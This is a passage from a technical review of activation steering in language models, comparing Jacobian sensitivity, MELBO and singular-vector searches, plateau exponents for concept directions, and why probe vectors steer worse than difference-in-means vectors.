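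Directions outside this small subspace could still affect the output, so Shafran and Geva's conclusion that only the subspace does is too strong. The eigenvalues are squared gains, so a direction with a third of the highest gain has only a ninth of the highest eigenvalue, but a long enough vector along it could still change the output. The count of sensitive directions also applies to a single activation, and these directions differ from one text to another.

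Part of the concentration comes from the next-token probabilities rather than from later blocks responding selectively. If only two tokens are plausible, only the difference between their logits matters, and $N$ is 1 whatever the blocks do. The count was already below 100 in the late layers, where few blocks remain. The lower counts in early layers are better evidence that the blocks in between respond selectively.

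Difference-in-means vectors had 90.4 per cent more sensitivity than random vectors of the same length, and probe vectors had 37.6 per cent more. These advantages are modest compared with a case where all the sensitivity is spread evenly over 1 per cent of the dimensions, in which a vector lying entirely within those dimensions would have ten times the sensitivity of a random one. By the same rough calculation, a typical difference-in-means vector has only about 2.5 to 4 per cent of its squared length in the sensitive directions. Most of the vector's length would then have little effect, which may be one reason steering needs large coefficients.

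### Sensitivity is not enough

A vector can change the output strongly without promoting the intended concept. Shafran and Geva represent a concept by a set of tokens. Let $r$ be 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others. For a small added vector $v$, the concept's total probability changes by approximately

$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv),$$

where $\sigma_p$ and $\mathrm{Corr}_p$ are the standard deviation and correlation over tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

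The first factor, $\sigma_p(Jv)$, is the sensitivity. The factor $\sigma_p(r)$ depends only on the total probability $P$ that the concept's tokens already have. It equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, which is 0.5 when $P$ is one half but about 0.03 when $P$ is one in a thousand. The correlation measures whether the logit changes favour the concept's tokens over the others.

To test the formula, the researchers applied difference-in-means vectors for 50 concepts to 16,000 web texts and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. The steering effect was 84 per cent smaller when sensitivity was low and 95 per cent smaller when $\sigma_p(r)$ was low. When the correlation was low, the vector could suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

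The effect also depends on which token is steered. In one prompt, box A was blue, box B was green, and the question was what colour box A was. The residual stream was most sensitive at the last token, but a vector for "green" had a correlation of only 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the word "green" seven tokens earlier. Adding the vector at the earlier word had a first-order effect on the probability of answering "green" that was 3.2 times as large as adding it at the last token.

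The best direction for promoting a concept varies between texts as well. In most of the models, a concept's best directions in two different texts had a cosine below 0.2. The average of many directions with pairwise cosines of 0.2 has a cosine of about 0.45 with each of them, so even a well-chosen fixed vector would be far from the best direction in any given text. When Shafran and Geva used one text's best direction in another text, it achieved at most 40 per cent of the correlation of the second text's own best direction, and under 10 per cent in early layers.

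These first-order predictions are still useful at ordinary steering strengths. The researchers steered only the quarter of tokens with the largest predicted effect and scored the text for both concept and fluency. This beat steering a random quarter in 19 of 20 settings, by 44.2 per cent on average. But gain at the unsteered activation can't fully explain the effect of a very long vector. In Shih and colleagues' supplementary test, removing the part of a function vector with a first-order effect on the answer hardly changed the vector's effect at full length.

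### Directions that work across contexts

For a fixed steering vector to work, later layers must respond to it in many texts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) also starts from Jacobians. According to Shafran and Geva, its method combines Jacobian effects over many contexts to find directions with consistent downstream effects. Such directions can exist despite the variation between texts, because directions that are mostly different in each text can still share a small component.

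Anthropic's summary of the work calls the resulting subspace the J-space. Patterns in it causally affect Claude's performance on certain tasks, even though they are smaller than other representations. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. If later layers read these patterns strongly, that would explain how small patterns can have a large effect. The different uses of "France" also suggest that several parts of the later layers read it.

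Task performance alone can't confirm that explanation. A direct test would compare how strongly later heads and neurons respond to vectors of equal length along J-space directions and along other directions. Information can also reach the output without passing through the J-space. When the researchers prevented Claude from using it, the model still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

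### Searching for directions with high gain

Instead of choosing a concept and computing a vector for it, one can search for vectors to which later layers respond strongly. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced a method of this kind, known as MELBO. It fixes the length $R$ of a vector $v$, adds the vector at an early layer and uses gradient ascent to increase the shift at a later layer $m$. In simplified form, the objective is

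$$\max_{\|v\|=R}\;\sum_i \|\delta_m^{(i)}(v)\|,$$

where $i$ runs over tokens and prompts. Different random starting points lead to different vectors. The search can also require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, which makes the results more diverse.

For most examples Mack and Turner tried, some intermediate length $R$ let the learned vectors change the text in varied ways while keeping it fluent. Random vectors of the same length usually only rephrased the text, if they changed it at all. Mack and Turner infer that if a vector has an unusually large effect for its length, later computations must use its direction.

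The inference is reasonable but partly circular, because the search selects vectors for their effect on layer $m$. A large shift there shows only that the search worked. The vector could be pushing activations into a region they never normally reach, or the shift could lie in directions that barely affect the logits. A learned vector that produces the same recognizable behaviour on prompts outside the search is better evidence.

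Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, replace the search with a linear calculation. They use the input directions with the highest gain in the Jacobian between two layers, and find them by power iteration. The basic version repeatedly multiplies a random vector by $T^\top T$, which multiplies its component along each $r_i$ by $\sigma_i^2$. If the two highest gains are 10 and 5, the ratio of the first component to the second grows fourfold each round, or about a thousandfold after five rounds. Finding several directions at once takes about as much computation as 15 forward passes for each pair of layers.

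They tested this on Qwen3-14B with seven of Anthropic's evaluations of risky behaviour. Both their method and MELBO steered more strongly than difference-in-means vectors made from paired prompts, and their effects carried over better from one evaluation to another. The two methods gave similar results on logits, while MELBO did slightly better on generated text. This suggests that the directions with the highest gain at the unsteered activation are often effective at the strengths used for steering. The size of the advantage depends partly on how one picks the direction to test, because a search returns several candidates and a contrast between prompts returns only one.

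There can be far more steering vectors than highly sensitive directions. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024) started with a vector found using MELBO and generated others perpendicular to it that had similar effects. If a model had 47 sensitive directions, 800 mutually perpendicular vectors could have, on average, at most 6 per cent of their squared length in the subspace spanned by those directions. Most of these vectors must therefore lie mainly outside the sensitive directions of any single activation. They could still work through their small component in the sensitive directions, through later layers that respond more weakly to other directions, or because the sensitive directions change from token to token.

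### Are concept directions special?

If later layers have components that read particular concepts, a change along one concept's direction should affect those layers more than a similar change split between two concepts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by rotating activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measuring how far the activations had moved by the second-to-last layer. For each direction, they took the median distance over 30 short texts.

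The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this distance passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, the researchers found the largest distance reached along each direction and set the threshold at half the smaller value. After making the two directions perpendicular to the activation and to each other, they rotated the activation towards mixtures $\cos\varphi\,d_1 + \sin\varphi\,d_2$ and found the breaking angle $\alpha(\varphi)$ for each mixture.

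To summarize the results, they assumed that the response to a change $x$ depends on a sum over special directions $f_i$ with weights $w_i$:

$$R(x) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\,|f_i\cdot x|^p\Big).$$

If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the breaking angles along the two pure directions, the angle for a mixture is then given by

$$\frac{1}{\sin^p\alpha(\varphi)} = \frac{\cos^p\varphi}{\sin^p\alpha_1} + \frac{\sin^p\varphi}{\sin^p\alpha_2}.$$

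If $\sin\alpha(\varphi)$ is plotted as the distance from the centre, with the pure directions as axes, the curve is an ellipse when $p = 2$, and neither pure direction is special compared with the mixtures. When $p$ is above 2, the curve bulges outwards because a mixture has to go further before the plateau ends. The best fit for a pair of directions representing wealth and gender was $p = 2.40$.

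The difference in angle is small. For two equally sensitive directions, the sine of the breaking angle for an even mixture is larger by a factor of

$$2^{\,1/2 - 1/p}.$$

At $p = 2.4$, the sine of the angle needed to break the plateau is 1.06 times as large for an even mixture of two perpendicular directions as for either pure direction. If each pure direction breaks the plateau at 30 degrees, the mixture breaks it at 32. The factor would be 1.12 at $p = 3$ and could not exceed 1.41 at any $p$. The experiment didn't test mixtures of many directions, but if the same formula holds for them, the difference grows. At $p = 2.4$, an even mixture of 100 perpendicular directions would need a sine 47 per cent larger than a pure direction does.

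The researchers fitted $p$ for pairs from six groups of directions in Gemma-2-9B:

| Type of direction | Mean $p$ | 95% interval | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means (contrastive) | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Average of random activation differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
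| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The contrastive group had 318 pairs made from 33 directions, covering topics such as sentiment, refusal, natural languages and programming languages. The intervals come from resampling directions, since pairs that share a direction aren't independent. The averaged random differences are the most useful control, and their low $p$ suggests that the contrastive result depends on the concept.

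The exponent $p$ doesn't measure gain, because each pure direction's own breaking angle sets the scale for its axis. Two weakly read directions could therefore have a high $p$, and two strongly read ones could have a $p$ of 2. MELBO directions had the lowest average $p$ of the three concept-like groups, although the method selects them for a large response. Differences in sensitivity between single directions were much larger than the 6 per cent loss from mixing, with a ratio of up to about 70 when the response was measured by KL.

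The contrastive result held under changes to the injection layer, the measurement layer, the threshold and the source of the texts. It also held when the researchers added the directions to the stream, as ordinary steering does, instead of rotating the stream towards them. Across these variations and five more models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B), the mean $p$ stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. For those five models, the paper reports results only for contrastive directions.

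In another test, the researchers gradually turned 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones. The median exponent $p$ fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. A more accurate direction for the same concept might therefore have a higher exponent than the ones they measured.

### What the exponent says about error correction

The test comes from the theory of superposition, in which later layers must respond to a real feature while ignoring small overlaps with many others. A response with $p = 2$ can't do this for more features than there are dimensions. For example, if three features have directions 60 degrees apart in a plane, the squares of any unit vector's projections onto them add up to 1.5, so the response is the same in every direction of the plane.

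A higher exponent removes this obstacle but doesn't guarantee that the features stand out. With $p = 6$, the sum in this example is 1.03 along each of the three directions and 0.84 halfway between them. With $p = 3$, it is 1.25 along the directions and 1.30 halfway between them, so mixtures of features would get a larger response than the features themselves. Features in a real stream should overlap much less than these three, so a moderate exponent is more useful there.

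Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried the method on a small network with known features. The network has 1,024 neurons and must recover a clean input of 4,096 to 16,384 coordinates, two of which are set to 1, from a version with noise added to every coordinate. The exponent $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 along the true features, and between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. The values measured in language models could therefore be too low because the features were estimated imperfectly. But the neurons in this network use a function that is almost flat near zero, which suppresses small inputs by design, so the experiment supports the measurement method more than the theory about language models.

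An exponent above 2 would also arise without crowding of features. If separate neurons with their own thresholds read wealth and gender, an even mixture of the two directions would have to go further to reach either threshold, even in a model with fewer features than dimensions. The test can't distinguish crowding from separate thresholds because its 33 contrastive directions are far fewer than the dimensions of Gemma's stream. But the researchers point out that concept directions still differ from controls, whatever causes the plateaus.

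A high exponent also isn't enough to identify a feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximize $p$ and found some with high exponents that didn't otherwise behave like features, though this work is preliminary and they haven't reported it in full.

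## High-variance directions and the failure of probe vectors

Two steering vectors for the same concept can last for very different numbers of layers. In *Stories in Space*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short stories and, after each sentence, rated from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or angry the story was. The researchers trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the last token's activation, then steered with the probes' weight vectors.

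Adding the happiness vector at layer 8 alone changed the happiness reading there, but the change disappeared within a few layers. Steering with probe vectors at a single layer didn't change the model's ratings. When vectors were added at layers 7 to 14, the change lasted until the output. Difference-in-means vectors needed only one layer. They also affected unintended emotions less than the probe vectors did, but their largest effect on the intended emotion was smaller.

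The researchers attributed the fading to self-repair but didn't test for it. Another possible explanation is that real activations vary much less along a probe vector than along a difference-in-means vector.

### Why the two vectors point in different directions

If real activations at a layer have covariance matrix $C$, their variance along a unit vector $u$ is $u^\top C u$. The principal components are the eigenvectors of $C$, ranked by variance. The first is the direction in which activations vary most, and each later one has the most variance among the directions perpendicular to those before it. The high-variance subspace is the span of the first few dozen or few hundred components, depending on the chosen cutoff.

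Suppose the stream has two coordinates, and happy and unhappy passages both have a variance of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. Suppose also that the average activation on happy passages minus the average on unhappy ones is $\Delta\mu = (5, 1)$. This is the difference-in-means vector, and 96 per cent of its squared length lies along the high-variance coordinate. If both groups follow a normal distribution, the best linear classifier has the weights

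$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu = \left(\tfrac{5}{100}, \tfrac{1}{1}\right) = (0.05, 1),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the groups. The classifier almost ignores the first coordinate, because a gap of 5 there is only half a standard deviation, while a gap of 1 along the second is a full standard deviation. Its weight vector has a cosine of 0.24 with the mean difference, which corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees.

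The probe vector is better for classification. Given one happy and one unhappy passage, it scores the happy one higher 79 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for a projection onto the mean difference. When the vectors are used for steering, however, adding five units of the mean difference moves an activation by about half a standard deviation along the first coordinate and one along the second. Five units of the probe vector move it five standard deviations along the second coordinate, where real activations almost never occur.

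A probe vector might fade because later layers make little use of its direction, or because their MLPs filter out the change as noise. This is an inference from the geometry, since *Stories in Space* doesn't report the variance along its vectors.

The variance explanation also assumes that later layers respond mainly to high-variance directions. Low variance doesn't by itself prevent them from responding strongly to a direction. A later neuron that had to detect happiness in this stream would do best with the same weights as the classifier. Five units of the probe vector would then change the neuron's input by 5, while five units of the mean difference would change it by only 1.2.

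### Other explanations for the fading

The result in *Stories in Space* could also come from the lengths of the vectors, which the paper doesn't report for this experiment. In the example, a probe vector 1.25 units long changes the probe's reading as much as the mean difference, which is 5.1 units long. If researchers chose coefficients that produced equal changes in the reading at the injection layer, the probe vector would be about a quarter as long as the mean difference and might be too short to leave an activation plateau.

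Part of the fading could also come from the measurement, because each layer has its own probe. If the layer 8 and layer 12 probes had weight vectors of equal length, 76 degrees apart, the reading would fall by three quarters even if the steering vector arrived intact. A difference between probes can't explain why the model's ratings stayed the same.

It is also uncertain how far the probe vectors differed from mean differences. The researchers fitted their probes with a penalty on large weights. For two groups, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ gives the direction

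$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

In the example, the cosine between this direction and the mean difference rises from 0.24 without a penalty to 0.61 at $\lambda = 10$ and 0.98 at $\lambda = 100$. A strongly penalized probe is therefore almost a difference-in-means vector, which would leave little difference between the two that variance could explain.

The effect of steering at layers 7 to 14 could have lasted because vectors were added repeatedly or because of their total length. If the eight vectors had the same length and direction, the skip connections would carry forward a component from the additions eight times as long as a single vector. Adding one vector at layer 8 with eight times the coefficient would show which explanation is right.

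Multiplying the classifier's weights by the within-group covariance turns $(0.05, 1)$ back into $(5, 1)$. As a further test, researchers could apply the same correction to the happiness probe and add the result at layer 8, scaled to the original probe vector's length. If the corrected vector lasted through the later layers and the original didn't, the difference would have to come from direction rather than length.

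### Comparing probes and mean differences at equal disturbance

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used the formula for $w_\lambda$ to move gradually from a probe to the mean difference. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, adding each direction at one layer a little before the middle of the network. So that no direction would score higher simply by disturbing the model more, they compared steering effects at the strengths that produced the same average KL divergence on 200 neutral sentences.

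They expressed $\lambda$ as a multiple of $\tau$, the average within-group variance per dimension. Classification worked best near $\lambda = \tau$, where the direction ranked a random pair of examples correctly 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the mean difference. Steering worked best with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, where the direction was much closer to the mean difference.

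The table gives the steering effect of the probe at $\lambda = \tau$ as a share of the mean difference's effect:

| Concept | Model | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

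The original runs computed the directions from texts that differed from the steering prompts. For sentiment, for example, the directions came from the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt was the review's first 24 words followed by the start of a sentence about the experience. With matched texts, the probe steered much worse than the mean difference in every case except truthfulness in Gemma. That exception reflects a weak baseline, because the mean difference's own effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 when the researchers removed an instruction from the prompt.

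These results support the contrast in *Stories in Space*, but the difference is smaller. In the same Llama model, adding a probe vector at one layer had between a fifth and three quarters of the effect of adding the mean difference. The experiments used different layers and concepts, so the total failure of the happiness vector could be a special case.

### Whether later layers absorb probe vectors

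Sadeghi and Becker explain most of the pattern with the rule that behaviour responds only to the part of the added vector that lies along the mean difference. At $\lambda = \tau$, the probe vector's cosine with the mean difference was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the probe vector had to be 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as the mean difference to cause the same KL divergence on neutral text. Multiplying the cosine by the length ratio predicts the probe vector's steering effect relative to that of the mean difference. For truthfulness in Llama, the prediction was 0.38 and the measured value was 0.21. Across all the directions tested, predictions and measurements correlated at 0.91 to 1.00.

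The length ratio implies that, per unit of length, the probe vectors disturbed the output about 67 to 77 per cent as much as the mean differences did. The sensitivities that Shafran and Geva measured at the output give a similar figure, about 72 per cent. So in these experiments, much of the probe vectors' effect survived the later layers, but a smaller share of it concerned the intended concept than for the mean differences.

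If the same was true in *Stories in Space*, the happiness vector may have changed something in the model other than its judgement of happiness. The probe readings alone can't rule this out.

Gemma provides evidence against the idea that high variance makes a vector effective. According to Sadeghi and Becker, its mean difference has a large component that helps with neither classification nor steering. The formula for $w_\lambda$ suggests that this component lies along the highest-variance directions. At $\lambda = 100\tau$, the formula at least halves a component only if the variance along it is at least 100 times the average. For truthfulness, the cosine rule predicted that the vector at this setting would have 0.58 times the mean difference's effect, which implies that the formula had removed a substantial part of the vector. The measured effect was 1.03 times the mean difference's, so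 removing much of the highest-variance part did not weaken steering for truthfulness.

### When mean differences also fail

A difference-in-means vector doesn't guarantee an effect either. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter transformer on a number game. The model had to combine up to six numbers to reach a target, and could backtrack from dead ends. Linear probes could predict from its activations whether the final answer would be right. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong solution, probes applied at the end of each scored the right one higher about 94 per cent of the time.

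Neither the probe vectors nor the mean differences consistently improved the model's reasoning, and neither did vectors optimized by gradient descent to make the right answer more likely. Low variance can't easily explain why all three kinds of vector failed. A more likely reason is that the next correct move depends on the numbers left and the target, so a fixed vector can't supply a different calculation for each puzzle.

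The consistency of the training examples may predict success better than variance does. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that difference-in-means vectors work better when the differences between pairs of examples point in similar directions. High variance can make these differences less consistent. In the two-coordinate example, the difference between random happy and unhappy passages averages 5 along the first coordinate, with a standard deviation of about 14, so individual differences would agree poorly with the average. Pairing texts that differ only in the concept removes much of this variation, so a direction can have high variance across ordinary text and still give consistent differences between matched pairs.

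### Whether variance predicts sensitivity

The best evidence that variance is related to a vector's effect comes from random directions. Lee and Heimersheim added uniformly random vectors, and random vectors with the covariance of real activations, to the residual stream entering layer 6 of GPT-2 small, over about 2 million tokens. At equal lengths, the covariance-matched vectors changed the output more.

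Let $s_i$ be the variance along principal component $i$ and $q_i$ the squared gain along it. For small shifts, the average squared gain of uniformly random vectors in $d$ dimensions, and approximately that of covariance-matched ones, are

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_i q_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sum_i s_i q_i}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

The second average is larger exactly when variance and squared gain are positively correlated across the components. If 40 of 4,000 components have a variance of 100 and the rest have a variance of 1, a covariance-matched vector has about half its squared length in those 40, compared with 1 per cent for a uniformly random vector. Lee and Heimersheim's result therefore suggests that later layers of GPT-2 small respond more strongly, on average, to directions in which activations vary more.

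This correlation can make other directions look special when they aren't. Earlier work had found that replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions much more than moving it the same distance in a uniformly random direction. Random directions matched to the covariance of real activations came much closer to the reconstruction's effect, but the gap varied by layer. Single feature directions from the autoencoders all had more effect than uniformly random ones, but whether they had more than covariance-matched ones depended on the autoencoder's type and sparsity.

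Covariance may not capture everything that matters about real activations. Giglemiani and colleagues moved activations at layer 1 of GPT-2 small towards other real activations or towards random points with the same mean and covariance. The final-layer distance rose fastest after a move of about 21 units on average for real targets and 26 for random ones. This is weak evidence, though, because moving towards another activation also erases part of the starting one.

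### High variance with little effect, and low variance with a large one

The correlation is an average, so many directions can depart from it. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* examined how activations varied between prompts in 18 models and found that the unembedding direction of the predicted token was nearly orthogonal to the main principal components. A large shift along those components can therefore reach the last layer without directly changing that token's logit much. It usually has to act through later blocks to affect which token is chosen.

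The same study set aside the direction of the predicted token, then disrupted groups of the other directions, ranked by variance. Disrupting the highest-variance group changed the text immediately, and disrupting the next group changed it several tokens later. This order is consistent with high-variance directions mattering more, but the disruption was a rotation, and the same rotation moves a larger component further. The remaining low-variance directions were also necessary at every step, so low variance along a vector is not evidence that later layers don't use it.

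Two other results are weaker evidence against the variance hypothesis than they appear. In the exponent test, principal components behaved like random directions, but that test doesn't measure gain. The other result comes from world action models, which predict future video and robot actions together. *SteerTrace* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest direction of a shift in these models held 41 to 66 per cent of the shift's squared length but reproduced at most 7 per cent of the intended effect.

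### Whether variance matters beyond strong readers

For small shifts, the shift at a later layer is $T\alpha v$, where $T$ is the product of Jacobians. The covariance of real activations doesn't appear in that expression, so variance can't matter on its own. High variance can only help if later layers also respond strongly to the same directions, as they seem to on average in GPT-2 small. The two don't always coincide, since the high-variance component of Gemma's mean difference had no useful effect.

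For shifts as large as those used in steering, variance could have its own effect, because it determines how unusual the steered activation is. A shift of 5 units stays within the normal range along a direction with a standard deviation of 10, but goes far outside it along one with a standard deviation of 1. An unusual activation might cross more of the MLPs' thresholds and cause a larger response, or later layers might push it back towards the normal range. None of these experiments separates such an effect from differences in gain.

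Researchers could separate the effects of variance and gain by choosing pairs of vectors with the same gain at the unsteered activation but very different variance. They would add both vectors at the same length, over a range of steering strengths, and track the projection coefficient and the output. If the high-variance vectors consistently lasted longer, variance would matter independently of gain. Until then, variance is best treated as a rough guide to which directions later components are likely to read strongly.
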